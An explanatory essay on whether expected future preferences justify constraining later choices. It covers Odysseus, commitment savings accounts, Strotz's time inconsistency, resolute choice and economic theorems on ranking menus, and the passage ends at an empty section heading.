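# Can Expected Future Preferences Justify Constraining Later Choices?

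## What does it mean to constrain a later choice because of an expected preference?

People often limit what they or others can choose later because of what they expect the later chooser to want. For example, a worker puts her savings where she cannot reach them, a legislature makes a law hard to repeal, or a company trains an AI system to hold to values that its later users may not share. Decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes) and welfare economics (the study of what makes people better or worse off) offer accounts of when such limits make sense.

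The standard example comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus must sail past the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and survive. In the translation on Perseus, a digital library of ancient texts, he tells his men to tie him to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begs for release. He then plugs their ears with wax. When he hears the song, he nods and frowns at them to untie him, but two of the crew add more rope. Once the ship is out of earshot, the men take out the wax and untie him.

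In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested a restricted savings account at a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Each client chose a month or a sum and could withdraw nothing until she reached it. The account paid 4 per cent a year, the same as the bank's ordinary savings account, so clients got no compensation for the restriction. The researchers offered it to 710 people, and 202 opened one. Nearly half of these were saving for a celebration such as Christmas or a village fiesta, and others were saving for school fees or a house.

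A *menu* is the set of options from which someone will later choose. In February, the saver's menu is to spend the money or leave it where it is. A *constraint* is a step taken now that removes options from a later menu or makes them more burdensome to choose, and a *precommitment* is a constraint that an agent places on its own later choices. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the source of much of the economics on this subject, Strotz (1955) allowed for both methods, saying that a person can precommit irrevocably or arrange a penalty for his future self if he misbehaves. The rope and the bank account are precommitments, but the wax is only a constraint because Odysseus put it in other men's ears.

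It helps to treat the man who orders himself tied up and the man who later strains against the ropes as two choosers, an *earlier self* and a *later self*, whose preferences may differ. This is an analytical device and doesn't settle what makes them one person.

### Why the later preference may differ

The best-studied reason is a predictable pull towards whatever is immediate, which economists call *present bias*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a woman who always prefers saving for a decent retirement when the choice is distant, but who prefers one more trivial indulgence as each chance to save comes near, and soon regrets it. Strotz stressed that the passage of time is enough to make such a person drop yesterday's plan, even if she has learned nothing new and her tastes have not changed unexpectedly. Ainslie, in *“Eyes open” self-control*, calls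 such preferences temporary and observes that the standard economic model of discounting does not allow for a regular tendency to form them. Economists usually write the strength of the pull as β, a number between 0 and 1 by which a person multiplies the value of everything that is not immediate. A lower β means a stronger bias.

Whether present bias leads people to precommit depends on whether they foresee it. A *naive* agent expects to keep its present preferences and so sees no reason to precommit, while a *sophisticated* agent correctly predicts the change. Ashraf and her co-authors designed their account for sophisticated agents, and they remark that a bank whose clients are mostly naive might not find such a product profitable. Most people seem to fall somewhere in between. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, report that studies measuring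 this awareness typically find it partial. *When Commitment Fails*, a study of Philippine savers, suggests that partly sophisticated people take on commitments too weak to hold them and then default, while fully sophisticated people are more cautious about committing at all.

A later preference may also differ because of new information. Suppose a woman saving for a new roof learns that the old one will last another ten years, and now wants the money for her business. Her ultimate aims have not changed, and holding her to the plan would frustrate the aims it served.

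The two cases can look identical from outside. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, had people choose a snack a week ahead and then gave them a surprise chance to change their minds. About half chose the healthy snack in advance, but only about a fifth did on the day. Many economists have read this as a textbook reversal caused by present bias. Strack and Taubinsky show that it need not be. Someone might have a one in five chance of feeling gorged on the day, in which case the unhealthy snack is worth 5 units less to him than the fruit, and a four in five chance of finding it worth 1 unit more. A week ahead, the unhealthy snack is worth on average 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 relative to the fruit, so he orders the fruit. Four times in five he then switches because he has found out how hungry he is, even though he has no present bias. The freedom to switch is worth 0.8 units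 to him on average, which he would lose if someone mistook his order for a resolution and held him to it.

Strack and Taubinsky prove that when the options lie along a single scale and each person likes them less the further they are in either direction from a favourite, a switch rules out this innocent explanation only if it happens every time. Switches that consistent are rare in practice.

Sometimes people's tastes or values change without any new information. The woman saving for the fiesta may stop caring about fiestas, even though she has learned nothing new about what they cost or who comes. This change does not wear off when a temptation passes, and no fact would have persuaded her earlier self to stop caring sooner. Economists tend to use terms that blur this case with present bias. Shefrin (2025) notes that when they speak of changing utility functions, they typically mean people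 who appear to change their minds over time, for instance by putting a task off until tomorrow and then putting it off again.

Finally, the constraint may itself change the person's preferences. Strotz called joining the army perhaps the supreme precommitment device open to most people. A recruit who signs up to escape an idle life gives up several years of other options, but those years may also leave him fond of order, or sick of it. Either way, he will later judge the decision by preferences it partly created. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) argue in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* that people underappreciate how their own behaviour affects their future utility, and so expect their later preferences to resemble their present ones more than they will.

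In real cases, it is seldom obvious whether a person's later preference comes from temptation or from new information. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses (the Latin name for Odysseus) to trust. Circe's warning, which he passed on to them, is good evidence that if he pleads, the song is the cause. But a captain under a spell and a captain who has just spotted a reef would both frown and nod at the crew, and men with wax in their ears could not ask which he was. Ulysses's orders made no exception for a reef. The bank's contract did make exceptions, allowing a client to withdraw her money early if she produced a hospital bill, a death certificate for a family member or official proof that she was moving away. No client used these exceptions in the first six months. Requiring a document is a crude but probably sensible way to tell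 new information from temptation.

### What follows from "I will want X"

Suppose the saver correctly predicts in November that she will want to spend the money in February. What this implies for her menu of options depends on how she uses the prediction.

The saver may treat the expected preference as a *forecast* of what she will do. Odysseus, for example, expects to order the ship towards the Sirens, gives that wish no weight of its own, and makes sure he cannot act on it. A forecaster who cannot bind herself can still drop the plans that she knows she will abandon and choose the best of the rest, which Strotz called *consistent planning*. Used as a forecast, "I will want X" supports removing X only with the further premise that the earlier preference ought to prevail. Without that premise, the saver has learned that she and her later self disagree, but not which of them is right.

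The same words can express a *claim* on behalf of the later self. Read and van Leeuwen hold that when a decision's results arrive later, what the person will want at that time ought to count. This is hard to dispute for snacks. Someone ordering on Monday for Friday's lunch should think about what she will feel like eating on Friday, and if she will want the pie, that is a reason to keep the pie on the menu. But if Odysseus followed the principle without qualification, he would steer for the Sirens. Anyone who accepts it therefore needs to explain which later preferences have authority, and forecasting those preferences can't settle that question.

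The expectation may also be a *reason to shape* the later preference, so that the conflict never arises. Strotz thought that parents do this when they teach thrift, because they expect children to discount the future steeply and train them out of it. He supposed that the training changes some children's tastes, so that precommitment has no appeal for them, while others learn to behave consistently but keep the old taste and occasionally splurge or binge. Odysseus also shaped a later preference when he put wax in his rowers' ears, which kept them from hearing the song that would have made them want to stop. He let his own longing form and only blocked its effect.

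The saver who will want her money in February has a reason to lock it up if she is using that preference to predict what she will do, and a reason to leave it within reach if she thinks the preference should count. If she would rather change the preference, she might do better to leave the account unlocked and stay away from the shops. Better prediction does not settle whether she should lock the money up, because greater certainty about what she will want strengthens the case on both sides.

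Whether the constraint is justified depends partly on why the preference changes. If the later self has new information, she knows everything the earlier self knew and more, which is a good reason to respect her preference. If the change comes from present bias, the later self will often return to the earlier ranking once the moment has passed, so the earlier self can say with some justification that she is acting for both. Neither argument applies when values have changed permanently. When the constraint itself will cause the change, whoever imposes it is shaping the later preference, intentionally or not.

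### How constraints differ

Constraints vary in how much choice they remove. Strotz, a professor, chose to have his annual salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he said he could have used the interest. This removed only his option to spend the summer's pay before the summer. Enlistment, by contrast, removes most of a person's choices about where to live and what to do all day.

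These constraints also differ in how long they last. The rope held Ulysses only during the Sirens' song. A Christmas Club, a savings scheme popular in the United States in the early twentieth century, held members to a schedule of deposits and limited withdrawals until Christmas. Duration can depend on what the later self does. Of the 202 Mindanao savers, 62 chose to restrict withdrawals until they reached a target sum rather than until a set date. If they stopped making deposits before reaching the target, their money could stay locked up indefinitely.

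Constraints also differ in how hard they are to escape. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, notes that precommitment devices can work by altering the choice situation or by altering the incentives, which roughly means removing an option or attaching a penalty to it. A promise is an everyday example of a penalty. Bagchi (2018), in *Contract & the Problem of Fickle People*, writes that if you have promised to pick up a friend, you can no longer spend the afternoon reading, even if you later decide that reading would be better. In practice you still can, but your friend will be angry. The Mindanao bank sold its savers a locked cash box to which only the bank had the key, and 167 of the 202 bought one, though the box was easy to break and its designers thought the barrier largely psychological. Even the target-sum account could be evaded, since a client could borrow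 the missing amount for five minutes, show it to the bank and withdraw everything, though nothing suggests that anyone did.

The remaining difference is whether people impose the constraint on themselves or on someone else. A parent who locks away the children's phones at bedtime is binding someone else. Elster (2000), in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to his second book on self-binding, mentions the wax in the rowers' ears to make this point, having come to doubt his earlier view that constitutions are mainly a way for people to bind themselves. The distinction matters because a saver who resents the restrictions on her account once agreed to them, while the children never agreed to theirs, and neither did citizens born after a constitution was written.

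Strotz found it easy to explain why people precommit, but was puzzled that they do not do it more. He reasoned that people are uncertain about what they will want and what opportunities they will have, so they will give something up to keep a wider choice. Every constraint of the kind described here relies on an expectation about a later preference despite that uncertainty. When is the expectation good enough to justify removing later options or putting a price on them, given how much the constraint removes, how long it lasts and how the chooser can get out of it? And whose preferences determine whether it was justified, those of the chooser who imposed it or those of the chooser who must later choose from the remaining options?

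## How do expected preferences determine which plans are feasible?

A person's budget limits which plans she can afford. Strotz argued that someone whose preferences will change faces a further limit, because she may abandon a plan halfway through even if she can afford it. This argument uses her expected preferences only as facts about what she will do, much as her income is a fact about what she can buy.

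### Why people revise their plans

Strotz imagined a person with a fixed stock of goods to consume over some period. He left out risk, so surprises cannot explain a change of plan. At each date τ she ranks complete plans by the sum, over all dates t, of

λ(t − τ) × u(c_t, t)

where c_t is what she consumes at date t, u is the satisfaction she gets from it then, and λ is the weight she gives that satisfaction from where she now stands. The weight depends only on how far away the date is, and the present has a weight of 1. Strotz's example is champagne on 26 September. If he values it more because that is his birthday, the extra value belongs in u and stays the same as the day approaches. If he values it more because it is close, the extra value belongs in λ and grows.

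The best plan at the outset spreads the stock so that one more unit would add the same weighted satisfaction at every date. But as Strotz pointed out, we know only that she will start to follow this plan. When she reconsiders, she weights each date by its distance from the new present, so the best plan for what remains may be different.

On Monday, a person with β = 0.5 and no other discounting gives Tuesday and Wednesday a weight of 0.5 each, so she plans to treat them alike. On Tuesday she gives Tuesday a weight of 1 and Wednesday 0.5, so she moves some of Wednesday's consumption to Tuesday. If she instead halved the weight with each day of delay, the weights for Tuesday and Wednesday would be 0.5 and 0.25 on Monday, and 1 and 0.5 on Tuesday. Tuesday would count twice as much as Wednesday on both occasions, so she would keep to her plan.

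Strotz proved that this holds generally. A person who keeps re-evaluating her plan will confirm it every time only if λ(t) = k^t for some constant k, meaning she discounts at a constant rate. He called this the harmony case. The rate can be high. Someone with k = 0.1 cares very little about next week, but she never breaks a plan because she already took this into account when she made it. The result depends on Strotz's assumption that a date's weight reflects only its distance from the present. In *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, Tyson (2006) gives the broader condition that the relative weight of any two future dates must be the same whenever the planner considers them.

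### Spendthrifts, precommitters and consistent planners

Strotz thought that most people start life giving too much weight to the near future, and he described three ways of living with this tendency. The *spendthrift* does not notice the conflict, so she follows each plan for a while and then replaces it with one that favours the new present. Tyson explains that if she reconsiders continuously, she follows each plan only for an instant, and her resulting behaviour may make no sense from any point of view she ever held. Strotz added that if she gave more weight to times further away, she would become a miser who saves for a treat and keeps postponing it.

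The *precommitter* notices the conflict and binds herself, like the actors in Strotz's paper who hire firms to manage their money. Strotz also noted that the US Army let volunteers begin their service with a furlough, which suited people who wanted the army's paternalism, but not yet. Precommitment is not always prudent. Someone who buys a used car on credit, with nothing due for two months, also binds her later self, but for a pleasure she can have now. Strotz thought the later self would predictably try to default on such a debt.

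The *consistent planner* also notices the conflict but does not precommit. She settles for the best plan that she will actually follow. Strotz thought that she would always prefer to precommit if she were certain of her later tastes and opportunities.

### An example with 6, 8 and 10

Suppose the Philippine saver has β = 0.5 and does not otherwise discount. At date 0 she chooses between two accounts. The ordinary account lets her take 6 units of satisfaction at date 1 or wait for 10 at date 2. The other account has worse terms and locks her into 8 at date 2.

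| Outcome | Value to her at date 0 | Value to her at date 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 at date 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 at date 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Locked 8 at date 2 | 4 | 4 |

If she is naive, she expects to wait for the 10. She therefore values the open menu at 5 and the locked 8 at 4, so she chooses the ordinary account. At date 1, the 6 is immediate and the 10 is worth only 5 to her, so she takes the 6. By her date 0 preferences, that 6 is worth 3, less than the 4 she assigned to the locked 8.

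If she is sophisticated, she knows at date 0 that she would take the 6. The 10 is on the menu and she could wait for it, but it is not attainable because she will not choose it. The open menu is therefore worth 3 to her, and she takes the locked 8. She would accept any locked sum above 6, so it can be reasonable to give up nearly 4 of the 10 for a lock.

She would do even better if she could lock in the 10 for free, since the 10 is worth 5 to her at date 0. The Mindanao account was close to this because savers gave up no interest. The Christmas Clubs paid low returns, so they were more like the locked 8.

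Being partly aware of the bias may not help. The saver will wait at date 1 only if β is at least 0.6, since 0.6 × 10 = 6. Suppose she knows that she is biased but estimates β at 0.7. She predicts that she'll value the 10 at 7 and wait for it, so she keeps the menu open and ends up with the 6, like the naive saver. Tyson complains that economists began assuming full sophistication largely because an influential paper called it standard practice. The papers cited there were only attempts to repair Strotz's theory, and did not examine whether real savers are fully sophisticated.

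Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, restate Strotz's rule as a way of ranking menus. A menu's value is the value the agent now places on the option she expects to pick from it later. Adding the 6 to a menu that contained only the 10 therefore lowers its value from 5 to 3, while adding an option she would not pick makes no difference. So if she strictly prefers the 10 alone to a menu with both, an outsider can infer that she expects to take the 6. Under this rule, uncertainty about what she will want cannot make a larger menu more valuable to her, although Strotz thought such uncertainty kept people from committing to more of their choices in advance.

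### What later economists corrected

The saver's three outcomes are in the same order as those in Peter Hammond's 1976 decision tree. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, uses that tree to show two odd features of consistent planning. Both the date-0 self and the date-1 self prefer the 10 to the locked 8, by 5 to 4, yet the sophisticated saver gets the 8, so the consistent plan is not a fair compromise between the two selves.

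The other oddity appears if the bank withdraws the 6. The saver can then choose the ordinary account, knowing that she will wait, and get the 10. So she picks the 8 when the bank offers all three outcomes and the 10 when it offers only the 8 and the 10. If someone simply ranked the outcomes and took the best, removing an outcome she had not chosen would not change her choice. The sophisticated saver's choice changes because she could not attain the 10 while the 6 was available.

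Strotz also mistakenly thought that the consistent planner should act as though she discounted at a constant rate, equal to the rate at which her true weights fall at the present moment. Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that she has to consider how she will weigh all the remaining dates. According to the economist Encarnacion, Strotz apparently accepted the criticism.

Pollak's counterexample used logarithmic utility, in which an extra unit of consumption matters half as much to someone who has twice as much. Suppose the agent has 120 units to consume over three dates and β = 0.5. At the first date her weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so she wants to consume 60, 30 and 30. The naive agent consumes 60 and expects to split the rest evenly. But at the second date her weights are 1 and 0.5, so she consumes 40 and leaves 20. The sophisticated agent knows from the start that she will split whatever remains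 two to one between the last two dates. Under logarithmic utility, this doesn't change how much she wants to leave for later dates, so she also consumes 60, 40 and 20.

All three selves would prefer 59, 39 and 22, if each counts only what she consumes from her own date onwards. The sophisticated agent knows this but can't carry out that plan, because if she left 61 units after the first date, her second self would consume about 41 of them instead of 39. Shefrin proves that the consistent plan is always inefficient in this way under hyperbolic discounting, a form of present bias in which the discount rate falls with delay. Every self would prefer the same alternative plan, with less consumption at every date but the last.

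An observer who saw only the sequence 60, 40 and 20 could not tell whether the agent had foreseen her bias. He could not even tell that she had one, because someone with fixed tastes and weights in the ratio 3:2:1 would consume the same amounts. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, call such plans effectively consistent and show that they can also arise under other kinds of utility.

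In general the two agents behave differently. *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?* (Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper, 2024) studies utility functions with a parameter θ, which measures how much a person dislikes uneven consumption over time. Logarithmic utility is the case θ = 1. The sophisticated agent saves a larger share of her wealth than the naive agent when θ is above 1, and a smaller share when it is below 1. This is probably because she expects her later self to overspend. She has a reason to save less, since her later self will waste part of her savings, and a reason to save more, since otherwise too little will be left for the last date. A strong dislike of uneven consumption favours saving more. The comparison is less predictable when the model includes uncertain wages or limits on borrowing. A government that wants people to save more may not succeed by teaching them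 about their own bias.

### When no consistent plan exists

If there are finitely many options, the agent can always find a consistent plan by working backwards from the last choice, though ties still complicate this. If the saver's β were exactly 0.6, she would be indifferent at date 1 between the 6 and the 10. At date 0 the open menu would be worth 6 to her if she would later wait and 3.6 if she would not, compared with 4.8 for the locked 8. Shefrin describes several rules that Ludwig von Auer proposed for such cases. Under his "dogmatic" rule, the later self breaks ties in favour of the earlier one, so the saver keeps the menu open. Under his "cautious" rule, she assumes the tie will be broken against her and takes the lock.

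When options vary continuously, a tie can leave the agent with no best plan at all. Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari, who in 1973 treated the selves as players in a game, gave the original example. Gul and Pesendorfer's version has four dates, β = 0.5, and satisfaction equal to the amount consumed:

- At date 1 the agent picks a number γ between 0.4 and 0.8 and consumes 1 − γ.
- At date 2 she picks either a patient course, with 0.4 now and 1 at each of the last two dates, or an impatient course, with 1 now and a further choice to come.
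- At date 3, if she took the impatient course, she chooses between γ at once and 1 at date 4.

At date 3 she will take γ if it is above 0.5 and wait if it is below. At date 2 she prefers the impatient course only if she expects to wait at date 3. At date 1 she wants her later self to be patient, so she wants γ above 0.5, but only just, because a higher γ leaves less to consume now. Setting γ at 0.51 is better than 0.52, and 0.501 is better still. At exactly 0.5 she will be indifferent at date 3. If she then waits, as her date-2 self would want, her date-2 self chooses the impatient course, and the plan's value at date 1 drops from almost 1.7 to 1.5. There is no smallest number above 0.5, so she has no best choice.

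Peleg and Yaari's remedy was to let later behaviour depend on the menus the agent has already faced. In this example, if she would respond to a γ of exactly 0.5 by taking it at once, she can safely choose 0.5 at date 1. Shefrin reports that Steven Goldman later proved that the game between the selves has a solution whenever their utilities are continuous. Gul and Pesendorfer object that the remedy often makes behaviour change abruptly when the menu changes slightly, which defeats much of the purpose of using continuous quantities. Asheim (1997) argues that a plan can fail to be consistent even if each self would respond optimally in every situation that might arise. These difficulties concern what a perfectly informed planner should do, and they seem unlikely to matter to someone choosing between two bank accounts.

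### Could she just decide to wait?

So far the saver has treated her choice at date 1 as something to forecast, but perhaps she should simply decide to wait. Edward McClennen, David Gauthier and Michael Bratman have each defended a version of this idea, called *resolute choice*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that adopting a plan can change what it is rational to do later, even if it doesn't change the payoffs. A resolute saver would keep the menu open, plan on the 10, and turn down the 6 at date 1 even though she then values it more. She would get the benefit of the free lock without needing a bank. Andreou points out that if rational people can do this, paying for precommitment may be needlessly roundabout, and perhaps only people who are irrationally irresolute need it.

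McClennen and Gauthier argue that a rational person deliberates in the way that serves her best overall, even when this requires an act that is not itself best for her. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is the hard case for this view. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you'll have the money before you would have to drink it. Someone who always chooses the best available act knows that she won't drink the toxin, so she cannot form the intention. McClennen and Gauthier conclude that it is rational to form the intention and then drink, which many philosophers find absurd.

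In Bratman's version, a planner should usually resist a change of plan that she would regret once the plan is over. This gives the saver a reason to hold out for the 10. It doesn't oblige anyone to drink the toxin, since a person who has the million and doesn't drink has little to regret.

Verbeek (*Rational Self-Commitment*, 2007) imagines a modern Ulysses walking home past a bar called the Sirens, where he expects his friends to call him in and his preference to change. Elster would advise him to take another route. On the view of preference that Verbeek attributes to Elster, preferring something means choosing it when offered, so nobody can choose against a preference. Scott Shapiro suggests that a real decision to go home already removes the option of going in. Verbeek objects that this would make weakness of will too easy to cure, and that it explains why Ulysses *cannot* enter the bar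 when the question was why he *should not*. Verbeek himself thinks the plan makes entering irrational but still possible, and that Ulysses has reason to decide early because he doubts he'll judge well with his friends shouting at him.

Verbeek is probably right that a decision can give someone a reason to act later, but she may not act on that reason. If the saver is resolute, she will wait, and the 10 is attainable. If she only intends to be resolute, she'll end up with the 6, like the naive saver. Resolute choice may therefore make more plans feasible, but before she turns down the lock, the saver still has to predict her own behaviour to know which plans those are.

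Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resolutions matter this much. Someone who interrupts writing a memo to surf the web can continue for one more second, and then another, as long as she stops in time, and she doesn't have to decide beforehand when that will be. That seems right for projects that can survive many small lapses, but it is less helpful to the saver, who has a single choice at date 1 and cannot make up for a bad one later.

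### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have argued over a similar question, often using a case from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to write a review. It would be best if he accepted and wrote it, and he is able to. But if he accepts, he will put it off and never write it, which is worse than letting someone else write it. Should he accept? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives another version, in which a guest at an ex-partner's wedding could behave well but would in fact get drunk and ruin the day.

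*Actualists* say that he should decline, because what he would actually do later affects what he ought to do now. *Possibilists* say that he should accept, because accepting and writing the review is the best thing he can do. *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, an entry in the online philosophy index PhilPapers, sets out the structure of these cases. The saver's choice, as she sees it at date 0, has the same structure. Keeping the menu open and waiting is best, taking the lock is second best, and keeping the menu open and giving in is worst.

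Possibilists object that actualism rewards bad character. The lazier Procrastinate is, the fewer reviews he has to write, and he can cite his own laziness as the excuse. Jackson and Pargetter reply that to find out whether he ought to accept, we compare accepting with what he would do otherwise, taking into account what would follow. To find out what he ought to do over the whole period, we compare all the courses of action open to him. On the first comparison he ought to decline, and on the second he ought to accept and write the review. He cannot do both, but an actualist can consistently advise him to decline and still blame him for not being someone who would accept and write.

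Actualists object that possibilist advice has predictably bad results. An editor who knew Procrastinate's habits would be foolish to count on his review, and it's hard to see why he should ignore the same evidence. A possibilist can answer that Procrastinate, unlike the editor, controls whether he writes the review, and that he evades responsibility for his future choice if he treats it as something outside his control. This reply is the most serious objection to Strotz's approach. It has most force when the later choice is close and largely within the person's control, and much less when they have broken the same resolution every month for years.

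*Probabilism* proposes a third position for those who believe that the future is open and that there may be no settled fact about what a person would freely do. A natural way to apply this to the saver is to assign probability p to her waiting at date 1. The open menu is then worth 5p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 2p, and she should take the locked 8 if she thinks she is more likely than not to give in.

The saver can plan around her later preference without approving of it, just as a person can plan within a small income without approving of being poor. Procrastinate can likewise decline the review while disliking his habit of putting things off. Whether the later preference deserves respect is a separate question, which Strotz thought might have no answer.

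Verbeek gives the example of Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls "totally yucky" but has watched slightly older boys and correctly expects that he'll soon want the company of girls. He can rule out a plan to avoid girls for life, since he won't keep to it. But unlike Ulysses, he has no reason to distrust the judgement he will have by then, so he has no reason to constrain his later choices.

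## Which later options should be removed when future tastes are uncertain?

The saver who chose between 6, 8 and 10 knew exactly what she would want at date 1, so she could work out which option to remove. Most people are less certain and may remove an option they will later have good reason to take. Two theorems in economics about ranking menus seem to support opposite advice.

### Two ways to value a menu

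In 1979 the economist David Kreps studied how someone would rank menus if she were unsure of her own later tastes. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, illustrate his idea with a person who must decide now on the menu from which she will order dinner on a night several months away. She goes through the tastes she might have by then, finds the best dish for each, and adds up the results:

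value of menu = sum over tastes s of [max over dishes b of U(b, s)]

Suppose a diner will have one of two equally likely tastes. Under one she values fish at 10 and steak at 4, and under the other she values fish at 2 and steak at 8. A menu with only fish is worth 6 on average, and so is a menu with only steak. A menu with both is worth 9, because she will order fish when she values it at 10 and steak when she values it at 8. Adding a dish never lowers the value of her best choice and may raise it, so no option is worth removing.

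Kreps also proved the converse. Suppose a person never prefers a smaller menu, and an addition that is worthless to her on one menu stays worthless when other options are added. She then ranks menus as if she had a list of possible later tastes in mind. If she prefers a menu with both fish and steak to a menu with either alone, this shows that she is unsure which she will want, since someone who knew would be content with one dish.

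Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, start from a different meal. In the morning a woman prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger, but she knows that by lunchtime she will crave the hamburger. Each dish has a value u, which reflects her morning ranking, and a value v, which reflects how much it tempts her. A menu A is then worth

max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

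At lunch she orders the dish with the highest u + v, a compromise between her morning ranking (u) and her craving (v). Her cost of self-control is the v of the most tempting dish minus the v of the dish she orders.

Let the vegetarian dish have u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger u = 4 and v = 4. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10 to her, and one with only the hamburger is worth 4. If the menu has both, she still orders the vegetarian dish, because its u + v is 10 and the hamburger's is 8, but resisting the hamburger reduces the menu's value by 4, to 6. If the hamburger's v rose to 8, she would give in, and the menu with both dishes would be worth only 4.

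She is therefore better off with the hamburger off the menu, even though she would not have ordered it. Under Strotz's rule, removing an option she would not choose could not benefit her. Gul and Pesendorfer treat his rule as the limiting case in which self-control is too difficult to exercise.

The two theorems are consistent because each relies on an assumption that rules out the cases the other covers. Kreps assumed that adding options never makes a menu worse. Gul and Pesendorfer assumed Set Betweenness, meaning that if a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, she ranks the combined menu somewhere between the two. The diner who values a menu of fish and steak at 9 and either dish alone at 6 violates Set Betweenness, and the woman avoiding the hamburger violates Kreps's assumption.

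### Tastes that count for a menu and tastes that count against it

Dekel and his co-authors dropped both assumptions. They kept some standard conditions, mainly that mixing two menus with a third in the same proportions does not change which of the two she prefers. They proved that such a person still ranks menus by a list of possible tastes, but each taste now has a positive or negative weight. The better a menu serves a taste, the more she likes the menu if the weight is positive, and the less she likes it if the weight is negative.

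With only positive weights, the formula reduces to Kreps's. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula has one taste with positive weight, u + v, and one with negative weight, v. Dekel and colleagues also showed that a stronger desire for flexibility means more tastes with positive weight, and a stronger desire for commitment means more with negative weight. They had to put lotteries on the menus to obtain a unique list of tastes, because in Kreps's original setting two lists with no taste in common can produce the same ranking.

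The general formula covers people whom neither earlier theorem describes. Suppose a menu with only a healthy snack is worth 10 to someone, and he will crave either something sweet or something salty, with equal chance. If the snack he craves is on the menu, resisting it lowers the menu's value to him by 4. Adding a sweet snack therefore reduces the menu's expected value to 8, since he has to resist it half the time. Adding a salty snack instead does the same. If he adds both, he always has to resist one, and the menu is worth 6. The combined menu is worse than either smaller one, which violates Set Betweenness. Gul and Pesendorfer knew of such cases and set them aside to stay close to the standard model. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that Set Betweenness excludes plausible kinds of temptation. Stovall (2013), in *Temptation with Uncertain Normative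 Preferences*, extends Gul and Pesendorfer's model to someone who expects temptation and is also unsure what will be best for her.

Whether to remove an option then depends on how its benefits and drawbacks compare across the possible tastes. In the vegetarian lunch example, suppose the woman will have missed breakfast with probability p. The hamburger would then be worth 14 by her morning ranking, and ordering it would be no lapse. Keeping it on the menu gains her 4 if she misses breakfast, but otherwise she loses 4 by having to resist it, so she should keep it if p is more than one half.

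### What a choice of menu does not reveal

An observer who sees her keep the hamburger cannot conclude that p is more than one half. She may think she is unlikely to miss breakfast, but expect to need the hamburger very badly if she does. A gain of 4 with probability one half adds 2 to the value of a menu, and so does a gain of 20 with probability one tenth.

Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, explains why this problem is general. If we change the probabilities in any list of tastes and rescale the intensity of each taste to compensate, every menu keeps its value, so we can't tell the two lists apart from people's choices among menus. This matters when designing a constraint from what people say they want. Workers who refuse a locked pension may expect to want the money often and mildly, or rarely and desperately. An exception for hardship might satisfy them if the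 need is rare and desperate, but probably not if it is frequent and mild.

Sadowski shows how to separate the two using the example of a retailer negotiating a supply contract. Tomorrow's demand may be high or low, and only she will observe it. The contract can depend on consumer confidence, which everyone will observe. Suppose confidence is equally likely to be high or low, and she is offered slightly better options for what she can order when demand is high. If she values an improvement of 0.1 under high confidence as much as one of 0.3 under low confidence, she must think high demand is three times as likely when confidence is high. A similar trade for low demand might show that she thinks it is a third as likely when confidence is high. Together, these trades would imply that she thinks the probability of high demand is 0.75 under high confidence and 0.25 under low confidence.

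The method works because confidence changes how likely each taste is without changing how much she values anything under it. It would fail if she could infer nothing about demand from confidence. Dekel and colleagues suggest using money in a similar way, provided its value to the person does not depend on her later taste. Another approach is to observe what people later choose from their menus. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) combines the two kinds of data for an agent who learns something privately before choosing and who dislikes having forgone alternatives on the menu. Her later choices identify what she learned, and her ranking of menus then identifies how strong that dislike is.

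### Do people pay for flexibility or for commitment?

*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) reports an experiment in which people could commit early to a decision about disclosing personal data or leave it until later. The researchers made one option or the other slightly more costly. When deciding early cost more, the odds of choosing "later" were about three times as high as at baseline. When waiting cost more, the shift towards deciding early was much smaller. Only a minority would pay for flexibility, but on average participants valued it more than commitment, and the researchers conclude that uncertainty explains participants' behaviour better than temptation does. That may well be right for personal data, though few people crave disclosure the way they might crave food.

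Weak demand for commitment is also poor evidence that people are not tempted. In *Commitment and Self-Control*, Noor (2005) considers a smoker who can choose today whether cigarettes will be available tomorrow. Earlier models assume that he is not tempted when he makes this choice, and so removes the cigarettes. But a menu that includes cigarettes may tempt him today, because it would let him smoke tomorrow. Removing them then takes self-control, and if it takes too much, he keeps them available. To an observer, he looks like Kreps's diner, who wants to keep her options open.

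Noor's theory would explain why people with serious self-control problems so rarely buy commitment. He cites an estimate that perfect financial commitment would be worth 36 per cent of consumption to a twenty-year-old. Yet contributions to Individual Retirement Accounts, which penalise early withdrawal, fell by 62 per cent after a 1986 US law removed the tax benefits for people on higher incomes. The withdrawal penalties had not changed, so most of these savers had apparently wanted the tax benefit more than the commitment. Ordinary uncertainty about future needs could also explain the fall. The models that follow assume that a person is free of temptation when she chooses the menu, but Noor gives a reason to doubt that this is always true.

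### The saver who learns something

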